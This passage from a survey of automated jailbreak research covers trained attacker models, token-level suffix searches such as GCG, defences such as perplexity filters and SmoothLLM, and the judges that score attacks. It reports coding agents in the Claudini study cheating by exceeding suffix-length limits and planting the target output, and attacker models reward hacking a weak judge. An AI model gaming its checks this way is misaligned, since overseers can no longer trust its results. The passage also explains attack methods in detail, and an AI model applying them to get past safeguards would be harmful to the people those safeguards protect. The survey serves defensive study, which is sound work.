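Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.2. A repetition prompt scores −1 on the first term, and the earlier investigator had a 10% chance of writing it, so its total is −1 + 0.46 = −0.54. A prompt that begins with a heading the answer would likely follow scores −3 on the first term, but the earlier investigator had a one-in-a-billion chance of writing it, so its total is −3 + 4.14 = 1.14. The investigator therefore shifts to writing headings and summaries, which the next round penalises. Li and colleagues keep the versions from all rounds and sample from the mixture, so repetition prompts still appear but don't make up most of the sample.

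The full objective adds terms for variety and fluency to the log-probability of the answer, which connects this approach with answer inversion. When both terms have a weight of 1, the ideal investigator writes each prompt in proportion to $p(y\mid x)\,p(x)$, as in Bayes' rule. Lower weights sharpen the distribution. Atoxia used a $\beta$ of 0.05 for most targets, and at that setting the ideal attacker would weight each question by the probability of the answer raised to the 20th power. A question twice as likely to produce the answer would then be about a million times as likely to be written. Real training stops far short of this ideal, but it pushes the attacker toward the questions most likely to produce the answer.

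On a subset of AdvBench, Li and colleagues report success rates of 100% against Llama 3.1 8B and 98% against Llama 3.3 70B. These results are hard to compare directly with Atoxia's because the seeds and targets differ, but they look stronger because the targets are newer than most of Atoxia's and one is much larger. Some successes may consist of the target repeating harmful text from the prompt, since repetition was among the strategies the finished investigators used for jailbreaks.

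Testers can use the same training to find other kinds of behaviour. They describe the criteria for a reply, one model writes a reply that meets them, and a second model finds a prompt to produce that reply. With this method, the investigators got the target to make false statements in 85% of cases.

### Learning strategies that work on many requests

The attackers described so far write a new question for each goal or answer. In *AUTO-RT*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) train a model to write general strategies, such as presenting the request as a scene in a play. A second model then applies each strategy to particular requests. A strategy that works on many requests points to a broader weakness in the target.

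It is also harder to find, so Liu and colleagues make two changes to help the attacker learn. The first saves effort by checking each prompt before sending it to the target. The program checks that the strategy doesn't repeat an earlier one and that the rewritten request still asks for the same thing. If either check fails, the program stops and gives a penalty.

The second change uses a weakened copy of the target, made by fine-tuning it on harmful answers. A prompt scores 0 if the weakened copy gives a safe reply, 1 if only the weakened copy gives a harmful one, and 2 if the real target does as well. The museum could use a version of its chatbot from halfway through training as the weakened copy. A strategy that gets the secret from that copy scores 1 even though the finished chatbot refuses, and the attacker can build on it.

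The copy must not be too weak. Liu and colleagues make a series of increasingly weakened copies and look for prompts that get a harmful reply from one copy but not from a weaker one. When these reversals suddenly become common, the extra fine-tuning has probably begun to damage the model, so they use the last copy before the increase.

They tested the method on 16 open models, using half of a HarmBench set for training and the other half for testing. Each figure is the share of test requests on which a strategy succeeded, averaged over the best 100 strategies.

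| Target model | Few-shot prompting | Plain reinforcement learning | Auto-RT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 29.6% | 32.0% | 56.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.6% | 6.2% | 48.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.7% | 44.9% | 44.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.8% | 0.5% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.4% | 14.6% | 15.0% |
| R2D2, trained to resist attacks | 27.2% | 8.6% | 12.5% |
| Average of all 16 | 21.3% | 21.8% | 38.4% |

On average, plain reinforcement learning did about as well as prompting with a few examples, so it seems to have been hardly worth the extra effort here. Auto-RT's lead is substantial but varies by model, and on some models it disappears. The figures for all three methods are also somewhat inflated, because Liu and colleagues chose the best 100 strategies by their success on the test requests themselves. A tester who had to choose before seeing those results would probably do worse.

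Auto-RT's advantage was clearest after the targets were defended against the first set of strategies. A method that evolves hand-written jailbreaks averaged 55.2% in the first round, well ahead of Auto-RT, but fell to 17.9% in the second, while Auto-RT stayed at 38.2%.

Auto-RT treated Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B as if their weights were unavailable, so it made the weakened version of each model by putting examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. It then averaged 14.9% on Llama and 14.5% on Qwen, compared with about 5% for plain reinforcement learning on each model.

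### Goals that were not in the training

A trained attacker would be more useful if it could handle a new kind of failure without more training. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) tested for this ability at Nvidia in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. They trained Qwen3 8B on 15 goals, most of them kinds of offensive content, and then gave it six it had not seen. The new goals mainly concerned code, such as getting the target to write malware or import software packages that do not exist.

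For each goal, a larger model writes specific examples, ways to disguise a request, and five yes-or-no questions for the judge. The attacker receives the goal with one example and one disguise, and writes a prompt. The reward is 1 for a successful attack, 0 for an unsuccessful one, and −0.2 if the program can't extract an attack from the output. A refusal should normally receive −0.2, so the reward discourages refusals. Beutel and colleagues had started from a model without safety training to avoid refusals, but Qwen3 8B had already been safety-trained.

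Training raised the share of successful prompts from 33.9% to 85% on the goals used in training and from 20.9% to 29.4% on new goals, so only a small part of the improvement carried over. Another version, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on the new goals. The 29.4% figure is the fairer estimate, because the team selected that attacker by its results on the training goals, as a tester facing an unknown goal would have to.

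The two tests also used different judges. For familiar goals, a large language model judged the attacks using the same kind of generated questions that had supplied the reward in training. For new goals, the team used fixed programs from garak, an open-source tool for testing language models. On some of the new goals, neither the trained nor the untrained attacker succeeded, because the generated instructions had changed the goal into something the program did not check for. Part of the gap between 85% and 29.4% therefore comes from the change of judge.

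In earlier trials, the team trained the attacker on one goal at a time, with a garak program as the judge, and saw clear reward hacking. The program for malware only checked whether the reply contained code, so the attacker learned to ask for a script without specifying anything harmful, and got a high score for harmless replies. The team found no significant reward hacking when they trained on many goals with generated questions. An attacker that has to satisfy many different tests probably gains less from exploiting the flaws in any one of them.

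Without a reward for variety, the trained attackers' successful prompts were slightly less varied on average than the untrained model's. Adding such a reward helped in one run, which also did better on new goals, but caused other runs to fail completely.

### When training is worth the cost

A trained attacker's main practical advantage is that it can write new questions quickly. Du and colleagues found that writing ten attempts took hardly any longer than writing one, while PAIR may need 90 queries to the target for each new seed. But training can use many queries. Padmakumar and colleagues had 36,220 training instructions and got their best results on familiar goals after three passes, which means at least 108,660 attacks. With that many queries, PAIR could work through about 1,200 seeds at its full budget. Training an attacker might therefore make sense for a company that tests every new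 version of a model, but a museum with four secrets has no reason to do it.

Atoxia needs far less data, only 312 training answers and a single pass, because every attempt earns an informative reward. But it needs the probability that the target model assigns to an answer chosen by the tester, which a chat interface doesn't provide. Testers of closed models have to either train the attacker against an open model and rely on its questions also working on the closed one, as Du and colleagues did with GPT-4o, or train it on a judge's verdicts, which give no useful signal for most early attempts. Developers testing their own models already have the probabilities. They can also train attacker and target in turn, so that each adapts to the other.

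Results can also differ considerably between runs. Beutel and colleagues found their method sensitive to small changes in the reward. If a single trained attacker finds nothing, that is therefore weak evidence of safety, because another run might have settled on a different kind of question.

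## How natural questions differ from token-level search

The attacker models described so far write sentences, but token-level search doesn't require its prompts to be readable. Zou and colleagues published the best-known version, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in 2023, and later studies use it as a standard comparison.

### Swapping tokens to get an agreeing first phrase

GCG leaves the seed question unchanged and adds a suffix of 20 tokens. It searches for a suffix that makes the target begin its reply with a phrase that agrees and repeats the request, such as "Sure, here is where the treasure-hunt prize is". A model that has begun this way usually goes on to answer. If $x_{1:n}$ is the prompt, including the suffix, and $x^\star$ is the agreeing phrase of $H$ tokens, the loss is

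$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^\star_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

If the museum's chatbot has a 0.0001 chance of starting its reply with the phrase, the loss is 9.2, and a suffix that raises the chance to 0.6 lowers the loss to 0.5.

The target phrase repeats the request to keep the reply on the subject. "Sure" alone would be too loose a target, because a suffix telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke would also produce it. A complete harmful answer would be too specific, because many other answers would serve equally well.

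Each step begins by computing the gradient of the loss, which requires the target's weights. For each of the 20 positions, the program uses the gradient to estimate how much each token in the vocabulary would lower the loss there. It keeps the 256 most promising tokens per position, or 5,120 possible swaps. The estimates are rough, so it picks 512 of these swaps at random, runs the target on each, and makes the swap with the lowest actual loss. After 500 steps it has run the target 256,000 times.

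An earlier method, AutoPrompt, works almost the same way as GCG but chooses one position in advance at each step. Because of this difference, GCG succeeded in 88% of attempts to make Vicuna 7B produce an exact string, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt.

GCG's 1-of-1 success rate was 99% on Vicuna 7B and 56% on Llama 2 7B when it optimised a separate suffix for each of 100 AdvBench requests. Zou and colleagues also optimised a single suffix on 25 requests, and it succeeded on 100 new requests 98% of the time for Vicuna and 84% for Llama 2. Chao and colleagues later measured a success rate of only 3% on Llama 2 with separate suffixes, and they attribute the lower rate mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge.

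Some suffixes also worked on models whose weights the team did not have. One that they optimised on Vicuna and another open model, Guanaco, succeeded for 47.4% of 388 requests on GPT-3.5, 29.1% on GPT-4 and 1.8% on Claude 2. Trying up to four suffixes per request raised these rates to 86.6%, 46.9% and 2.1%. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's output. Transfer improved during the first half of a search and then declined while the loss kept falling, so longer searches did not always help. The suffixes that Chao and colleagues stored initially worked for 47% of seeds on GPT-3.5, but by June 2024 the rate on GPT models was about 5%, probably because OpenAI had patched the weakness.

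### Methods between the two extremes

Random search needs only the target's output probabilities, not its gradients. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) change a few neighbouring tokens at a random place in a 25-token suffix, and keep the change if it makes the target more likely to start its reply with "Sure". A long hand-written template around the seed question keeps the reply on the subject, so the suffix is less likely to produce "Sure" without an answer.

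The search can also start from a suffix that worked on an easier request. In the museum example, a suffix that got the chatbot to say what the prize is could be the starting point for finding one that gets it to say where the prize is. With up to ten restarts of 10,000 steps each, the method got models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o to comply with all 50 AdvBench requests tested. But on GPT-3.5 the template achieved this without any suffix, so success there may not be due to token-level search.

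*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) keeps the agreeing phrase as the goal but searches over words and sentences. It starts with a jailbreak written by a person, which in the museum example could be a scene in which a pirate tells the crew where the prize is, and has a language model produce variations. The program scores each version by the probability of the agreeing phrase, keeps the best versions, and makes new ones by exchanging sentences between pairs and rewriting the results. It also scores individual words, so if prompts containing "captain" score better on average than those containing "sailor", it puts "captain" into more of the new prompts.

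This genetic search succeeded on 60.8% of 520 AdvBench requests on Llama 2 7B, compared with 45.4% for GCG and 2.3% for the original hand-written prompt. Its prompts also transferred better, with those made on Llama 2 working for 65.8% of requests on GPT-3.5, against 16.5% for GCG. All of these figures come from keyword matching. But the starting prompt contributed a good deal. In a simpler version of the search, starting from it instead of a plain instruction of similar length raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 from 30.2% to 45.4%. AutoDAN therefore partly measures whether a model still has a weakness that users had already found.

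Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, train a model to write the suffix. Their loss adds a penalty for improbable text:

$$\mathcal{L}(x,q,y) = -\sum_t \frac{1}{t}\log p_{\text{target}}(y_t \mid x,q,y_{<t}) \;-\; \lambda \sum_t \log p_{\text{base}}(q_t \mid x,q_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the seed, $q$ is the suffix and $y$ is the agreeing phrase. The factor $1/t$ gives the first tokens of the phrase the most weight. The second sum measures how improbable the suffix looks to an ordinary language model, and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters. With invented figures for two suffixes:

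| Suffix | First sum | Second sum, before weighting | Loss at $\lambda$ = 0.01 | Loss at $\lambda$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled | 0.5 | 60 | 1.10 | 6.50 |
| Readable | 2.0 | 15 | 2.15 | 3.50 |

The method favors the garbled suffix at the lower setting and the readable one at the higher setting. Training alternates between searching for low-loss suffixes and fine-tuning the attacker on them, and it uses the target's output probabilities but not its gradients. The trained attacker writes a suffix in one or two seconds, whereas the older searches take between 20 minutes and several hours, according to Paulus and colleagues.

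The suffixes are less readable than this design suggests. Addepalli and colleagues found the least probable five-word stretch in each prompt, then averaged the log-likelihoods of these stretches for each method. Values closer to zero mean more ordinary text.

| Source of the prompts | Log-likelihood of the least probable stretch | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Seed questions | −48 | 86 |
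| ReG-QA | −55 | 101 |
| PAIR | −58 | 502 |
| AdvPrompter | −106 | 200 |
| GCG | −145 | 193 |
| Random search with template | −368 | 2,182 |

By this measure, AdvPrompter is closer to GCG than to PAIR, and the example that Addepalli and colleagues print ends in fragments of markup. They also had GPT-4o pick the most natural of several jailbreaks for each seed, and it picked the ReG-QA question 96% of the time. That result is less informative because they had instructed GPT-4o to avoid role-play and meaningless symbols, which ruled out most of the other jailbreaks.

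### What each kind of success means for a developer

| Method | Access to the target | Cost of a prompt | How it reads | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Weights | About 256,000 runs of the target | Seed plus a garbled suffix | Unusual input |
| Random search | Output probabilities | 2 to about 1,000 queries on average, after preparation | Long template plus a garbled suffix | The template, the suffix or both |
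| AutoDAN | Output probabilities | About 12 minutes on one GPU | Fluent but contrived | A known style of jailbreak |
| AdvPrompter | Output probabilities, in training only | One or two seconds, after training | Seed plus a partly readable suffix | The added context or odd text |
| ReG-QA | None while writing | Two model calls, with up to ten questions from each answer | An ordinary question | Wording that safety training did not cover |

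A GCG prompt still contains the seed question word for word. The target refuses that question without the suffix, so safety training covered the request and the suffix overrode the refusal. The museum could block many of these attacks by screening out garbled messages, without changing the chatbot. But if the chatbot reveals the prize when someone asks what is behind the ship's clock, screening for odd text can't help, because ordinary visitors write that way too. The museum then has to change what the chatbot has learned about the secret.

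The two kinds of weakness overlap somewhat. When suffixes from Zou and colleagues failed on GPT-3.5, one of the researchers reworded the readable part of the prompt, spending at most 30 seconds on each request, and got nearly all of them to work. The suffix and the wording evidently both contributed. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) argues that meaning-preserving rewrites of GCG's strings offer a reasonable explanation of how the strings work. If so, some suffixes that look like noise to a person may contain an instruction the model can use.

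Outsiders can run GCG directly on any model whose weights are public, but to attack a model they can reach only through a chat window, they have to rely on attacks developed on other models transferring to it.

### How a perplexity filter separates them

Perplexity measures how improbable a text looks to a language model. For tokens $w_1, \ldots, w_T$ it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_{<t})\right)$$

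Two four-token strings with made-up probabilities show the difference:

| String | Token probabilities | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Where is the clock" | 0.05, 0.2, 0.5, 0.002 | $10^{-5}$ | 18 |
| "clock ing purple seven" | 0.0001, 0.001, 0.0002, 0.0005 | $10^{-14}$ | 3,162 |

A filter that blocks text with a perplexity above 100 can let a natural question through while stopping a string of unrelated tokens. Liu and colleagues measured average perplexities between 459 and 1,532 for GCG's token-level prompts, depending on the target model, and between 39 and 54 for AutoDAN's readable ones. When they filtered prompts using a threshold based on the AdvBench requests themselves, GCG's success rate fell from 97% to 39% on Vicuna 7B and from 45% to zero on Llama 2 7B, while AutoDAN's did not fall.

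The filter averages over the whole prompt, so fluent text can hide a garbled part. If the tokens in the museum's prompts are about as probable as those in the table, a seven-token seed with a 20-token garbled suffix has a perplexity of about 825, while 500 tokens of fluent template with a 25-token garbled suffix have a perplexity of only about 23. This is probably why the perplexity filter that Chao and colleagues tested on Vicuna 13B cut GCG's success rate from 80% to 3% but random search's only from 89% to 88%. Checking short stretches separately should catch such prompts, since random search has by far the least probable stretch of any method in the earlier table. It would also block more visitors who paste in a catalogue number or make several typing errors. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) is the usual reference for this kind of filter.

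### Defences that change the prompt

Other defences alter the prompt and check whether the attack still works. The simplest deletes every word that isn't in an English dictionary. Synonym substitution swaps each word for a synonym with 5% probability.

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, make several copies of the prompt and change some of the characters in each at random. The target answers every copy and a judge checks the replies. With $N$ copies $Q_1, \ldots, Q_N$, the vote is

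$$V = \mathbb{1}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \text{JB}(\text{LLM}(Q_j)) > \gamma\right]$$

where JB is 1 for a harmful reply and $\gamma$ is normally one half. The system then returns one of the replies that agrees with the vote.

The method relies on garbled suffixes being fragile. Randomly replacing 10% of a GCG suffix's characters brought its success rate below 1%. If the changes disable a suffix in 80% of copies, the chatbot returns a safe reply 99.4% of the time with ten copies. A natural question usually keeps its meaning despite a few typing errors, so the changes might disable it in only 30% of copies. Because the vote strengthens whichever result is more common, ten copies would then give a safe reply just 15% of the time, compared with 30% for a single altered copy.

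Querying Llama 2 with just two copies of a prompt, with characters replaced at random, cut GCG's success rate from 52% to 3.1%. The defense also makes ordinary answers somewhat worse. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Semantic smoothing tries to reduce this damage by rewriting the copies without changing their meaning.

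### The comparison on GPT-3.5

Addepalli and colleagues compared ReG-QA with three attacks whose results they took from the JailbreakBench leaderboard. These are the shares of the 100 seeds that each attack broke on GPT-3.5:

| Attack | No defence | Non-dictionary words removed | Synonym substitution | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 47% | 9% | 15% | 0% |
| Random search | 93% | 11% | 5% | 4% |
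| PAIR | 71% | 18% | 21% | 5% |
| ReG-QA | 95% | 88% | 84% | 82% |

They conclude that natural questions are much more stable than existing attacks. GCG's fall is expected because its suffix is garbled. PAIR's fall is puzzling because its prompts are in fluent English, so deleting non-dictionary words should hardly affect them.

The leaderboard's other results for PAIR suggest an answer:

| Target model | No defence | Perplexity filter | Non-dictionary words removed | Synonym substitution | SmoothLLM |
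|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 69% | 69% | 61% | 22% | 55% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71% | 17% | 18% | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4 | 34% | 30% | 25% | 24% | 19% |

A perplexity filter should let fluent prompts through, and on Vicuna it blocked none of the prompts that worked. On GPT-3.5, however, PAIR's success rate fell from 71% to 17%. Three quite different defences left it at almost the same level, between 17% and 21%. Most likely, many of the stored prompts no longer worked on GPT-3.5 when Chao and colleagues sent them again, with or without a defence. OpenAI may have changed the model, as it probably did in the case of GCG. If the prompts had stopped working, the first two defences in the comparison did little or nothing against PAIR on GPT-3.5. Repeating the undefended test on the same day as the defended ones would have settled this.

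Random search shows the same pattern, but more weakly. The perplexity filter lowered it from 93% to 61% on GPT-3.5 but hardly affected it on Vicuna.

PAIR is vulnerable to changes of wording, as synonym substitution on Vicuna shows. Length is probably part of the reason. Assuming six characters per word, a PAIR prompt has about 84 words and a ReG-QA question about 17. If each word has a 5% chance of changing, the PAIR prompt stays unchanged about 1% of the time and the ReG-QA question about 42%. Most of PAIR's successful prompts also depend on a role-play scene, which a few badly chosen synonyms can disrupt. PAIR also stops at the first success, so its stored prompt may be one that barely worked.

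### Whether each attack had the same number of tries

ReG-QA had many more prompts per seed than the other attacks. Chao and colleagues stored one prompt per seed for each attack and sent it through each defence. ReG-QA's 95% success rate without a defence is the share of seeds for which at least one of about 1,000 questions worked. Addepalli and colleagues do not say how many questions they then sent through the defences.

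The ReG-QA paper gives reasons for the query budget it used in tests without defenses. On GPT-4, random search used about 1,000 queries per seed and succeeded on 78% of seeds, against 82% for ReG-QA. But on GPT-3.5, random search averaged 3 queries and PAIR 30. Also, a fair budget for finding a prompt doesn't make it fair to replay that prompt later.

Having many successful prompts per seed could make an attack much harder to stop. In the one-try experiment on GPT-3.5, ReG-QA averaged 123 successful questions per seed. If a defence stops each successful prompt independently with 95% probability, an attack with one stored prompt per seed still succeeds on 5% of seeds, while an attack with 123 succeeds on 99.8%, even though its individual prompts are no more robust. Questions about the same seed probably succeed and fail together to some extent, so the true advantage would be smaller.

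ReG-QA's losses fit this explanation. In the same experiment, 10% of seeds had between one and nine successful questions, and those are the seeds for which a defence could most easily block every successful question. ReG-QA lost between 7 and 13 points in the comparison.

Addepalli and colleagues also used a different judge from Chao and colleagues, replaced the Llama-based models inside the defences, and left out Erase-and-Check. This defence deletes parts of the prompt and checks the rest with a safety classifier. Chao and colleagues considered it the most solid of their main defences, and with it on GPT-3.5, the other three attacks succeeded at most 8% of the time.

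Natural questions probably still survive these defences better than garbled suffixes, because the defences detect oddness or fragility and a short, plain question has little of either. How much better is unknown. To find out, a tester could pick one successful question per seed at random before turning on the defence, then replay only that question. The tester could also rerun the other attacks against the defended model with an equal query budget. Chao and colleagues note that replaying old prompts gives only a lower bound on what an attack designed for the defence could do.

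### Optimisers written by coding agents

GCG dates from 2023, and more than 30 related methods have followed it. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave coding agents a library of 33 existing methods and their results, and asked them to write a better one. The agents write a program that searches for suffixes, run it with a fixed amount of compute, read the score and try again. The loop resembles AutoRISE's, but these programs need the target model's weights.

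The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. An attack succeeded if the model labelled a harmful message as safe. On 40 queries that the agents had not seen, the best existing method succeeded 48% of the time. Two separate runs with Claude Opus 4.6 produced methods that reached 75% and 80%.

The second target, Meta-SecAlign-70B, was trained to ignore instructions planted in the material it reads. The attack had to make it output one fixed, harmless word. The best agent-written methods succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best existing method succeeded on 82% after automatic tuning. The agents had developed their methods on three unrelated models, with random strings of tokens as the goal, so the improvement came from better general search rather than a quirk of the target.

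Most of the new methods combined parts of old ones and adjusted their settings. The few new ideas mainly helped the search escape when it got stuck. The library was essential, since Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 on one task with it, but only 2.12 when starting from GCG alone, even with internet access.

The agents also sometimes cheated. In one run, after about 95 versions, Claude began making the suffix longer than allowed and starting each search from the previous best suffix. This lowered the training loss without improving results on new queries. One GPT-5.5 version put the required output into the starting text, much like the repetition trick that trained investigators had found, and the researchers excluded it from the main comparison.

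These results make older reports of resistance to token-level search less reassuring, because a defence that stopped GCG may not stop a better optimiser. *Claudini* proposes that any new defence should have to withstand attacks developed this way. However, the agents' score rewarded only low loss, not readable text, so a filter that checks short stretches of a prompt may still catch many of the suffixes they find.

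## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Every attack success rate depends on the judge used to classify the target model's replies. Suppose four visitors ask the museum's chatbot where the prize is, and the judge is a list of refusal phrases. A reply counts as a success for the attack if it contains none of those phrases.

| Reply | Judge's verdict | Reveals the prize? |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I can't tell you that." | Failure | No |
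| "Finding it is half the fun! Have you tried the café?" | Success | No |
| "I'm sorry to spoil the surprise, but it's behind the ship's clock." | Failure | Yes |
| "It's behind the ship's clock." | Success | Yes |

The judge counts the remark about the café as a leak (a false positive) and misses the leak that comes with an apology (a false negative). A judge's false-positive rate is the share of harmless replies that it counts as successful attacks, and its false-negative rate is the share of harmful replies that it misses.

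### The kinds of judge

Besides keyword lists, testers use language models given written instructions (prompted judges), classifiers trained to recognize successful attacks, and human raters. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 red-teaming papers. Of these, 39 used classifiers, 35 used prompted judges, 14 used keyword lists and 13 used human raters, with some papers using several methods. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none, so what counted as harm often depended on a judge that someone else had built.

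A prompted judge usually reads both the request and the reply. So does HarmBench's classifier, a version of Llama 2 13B that Mazeika and colleagues trained on data from GPT-4. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) reprints the classifier's instructions, under which vague or very short answers and replies that only discuss the harmful behaviour do not count as successful attacks. OpenAI's moderation classifier scores only the reply.

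### How often judges are wrong

Several teams have compared judges with people's labels. Addepalli and colleagues chose the judge for ReG-QA by testing candidates on 300 labelled replies from JailbreakBench. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana used 596 labelled replies from HarmBench and 1,361 from StrongREJECT, a benchmark from Souly, Lu and colleagues' *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). Wan and colleagues labelled 1,040 replies that two Llama models gave to GCG prompts. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested the HarmBench classifier on 596 replies, and its figures are consistent with these being the same HarmBench replies that Davis and colleagues used.

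| Judge | Labelled replies | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases at the start of the reply | StrongREJECT | 67% | 4% |
| Refusal phrases at the start of the reply | HarmBench | 44% | 10% |
| Refusal phrases | GCG replies | 3% | 15% |
| GPT-4o mini, JailbreakBench instructions | JailbreakBench | 11% | 23% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024), JailbreakBench instructions | JailbreakBench | 20% | 2% |
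| GPT-4o (August 2024), PAIR instructions | JailbreakBench | 5% | 51% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, yes-or-no question | StrongREJECT | 1% | 97% |
| Gemma 4 12B, yes-or-no question | StrongREJECT | 10% | 44% |
| HarmBench classifier | HarmBench | 16% | 3% |
| HarmBench classifier | GCG replies | 1% | 44% |
| OpenAI moderation classifier | GCG replies | 5% | 73% |

Keyword lists work well on the GCG replies because most are plain refusals in standard words, but they do badly when a model deflects, warns or writes nonsense. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Keyword matching counted the attack as successful on 96.0% of requests, but a Qwen model using the StrongREJECT rubric counted only 2.7%. Of the 50 replies they read, 31 just translated the request back into English.

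A prompted judge's accuracy depends on both its instructions and its model. The same version of GPT-4o missed half of the harmful replies with PAIR's instructions and almost none with JailbreakBench's, but with the latter it flagged four times as many harmless replies. Addepalli and colleagues chose GPT-4o mini with JailbreakBench's instructions, partly because it was cheap. Its error rates correspond to missing 25 of 110 harmful replies and flagging 20 of 190 harmless ones, an agreement of 85.0%.

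Davis and colleagues also ran I-GCG, an improved version of GCG, with different models as the judge. Its success rate was 6% with Qwen and 88% with Gemma. Each judge also took part in its own run of the attack, so some of that gap may come from different prompts. The judges were small models, and larger ones would probably disagree less.

The HarmBench classifier's two false-negative rates reflect different definitions of harm. In the GCG set, it missed 16 harmful replies from Llama 3, and 14 of those answered requests for misinformation such as fake reviews. Wan and colleagues counted fake news as harmful if it could plausibly do damage, while the classifier counts only unambiguous examples of the requested behaviour. OpenAI's moderation classifier has no misinformation category, and it flagged many refusals because they mentioned bombs.

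The hardest test comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which used 6,642 human-labelled replies from attacks on four open models. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four well-known judges did only slightly better on average than a coin flip. However, the researchers had labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged, which excluded plain refusals, the easiest cases. The result therefore doesn't measure a judge's overall accuracy, but it is a good reason to be cautious about reported successes.

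Davis and colleagues suggest judging by inversion, in which a model sees only the reply and writes the request it would answer. The attack counts as a success if this reconstruction matches the original request better than it matches most of five decoys, which are similar requests for something slightly different. From the museum's reply "Families finish in the maritime gallery", the model would reconstruct "Where does the hunt end?", which doesn't match "Where is the prize?" On the StrongREJECT replies, this method had a false-positive rate of 9% to 11% and missed between 30% and 43% of the harmful ones. It narrowed the range for I-GCG to between 36% and 48%.

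### Human raters

People disagree with one another as well. Researchers often report agreement as kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), two people agreed on 76.0% of 288 replies. If each called half of the replies harmful, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.52. GPT-5 mini agreed with each person on about 82%, which suggests that it was roughly as consistent as a person, but the labels are too noisy to support a much stronger conclusion.

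Raters probably find it easier to agree on whether a reply completely answers a request than on whether it is harmful, because completeness is a clearer standard. Three raters in *JailMeter* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.86 when judging completeness, while graduate students in *Speak Easy* (2025) reached 0.622 when judging harm, though the two groups rated different replies, which may explain part of the gap. Raters also need to know the subject. Wan and colleagues point out that someone who can tell whether code would work may not know whether a claim about an unfamiliar country is false.

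A museum can't have staff read thousands of replies, so it has to choose which ones to check. Good candidates are the replies that an automatic judge scores inconsistently. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the judge scored each reply five times, and on the 341 replies where its verdicts were split, it agreed with a human rater no more often than chance.

### How the judge changes a result

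Du and colleagues scored Atoxia's transfer to GPT-4o by keywords and by a GPT-4 evaluation. With the attacker trained against Llama 2 and one try for each of the 104 seed questions, the success rate was 41.4% by keywords and 25.0% by GPT-4, a difference of 17 questions. With ten tries, the rates were 66.3% and 61.5%. The gap probably narrowed because many seeds that gave a false positive on the first try had given a real success by the tenth.

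The choice of judge also changed which attacker looked better. The attacker trained against Llama 3 had a higher 1-of-10 rate by keywords (71.2%) but a lower one by the GPT-4 evaluation (54.8%). Even the GPT-4 evaluation is not ideal, because it measured whether a reply was toxic rather than whether it answered the request.

The choice of judge can also change which target model appears more vulnerable. With the HarmBench classifier, GCG's success rate was 4.4% on Llama 2 and 1.9% on Llama 3. With OpenAI's classifier, it was 3.5% on Llama 2 and 7.7% on Llama 3. The human labels showed almost no difference between the models. Large gaps are more reliable. All eight judges that Wan and colleagues tested rated an attack that removes refusal from inside the network at least 58 points above GCG.

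### The arithmetic of many tries

If each question has a chance $p$ of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

On GPT-4o, an average of 36 of ReG-QA's 1,000 questions per seed succeeded, or 3.6%. If every seed had this same success rate, at least one question would succeed for about 31% of seeds within ten tries, and for practically all seeds within 1,000. The measured rate for 1,000 tries was 89%.

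The seeds were not alike. Suppose the museum's four secrets differ in how easily they leak:

| Secret | Chance per question | Broken in 10 tries | Broken in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer to the last riddle | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The code for the box | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| The hiding place | 4% | 34% | 100% |
| What the prize is | 10% | 65% | 100% |
| Average | 3.75% | 27% | 75% |

If every secret had the average chance of 3.75%, the last two averages would be 32% and 100%. Uneven chances lower both, because extra successes on an easy seed raise the average per question, but the seed still counts as broken only once.

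GPT-4o's results varied widely between seeds. Of the 100 seeds, 11 had no successes, 21 had between one and nine, 60 had between ten and 99, and eight had at least 100. If all the seeds had been alike, the standard deviation would have been about 6 successes instead of 43. The 31% figure for ten tries is therefore probably too high. Questions written from the same answer are also likely to succeed or fail together, which would make the true figure lower still.

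### How false positives add up

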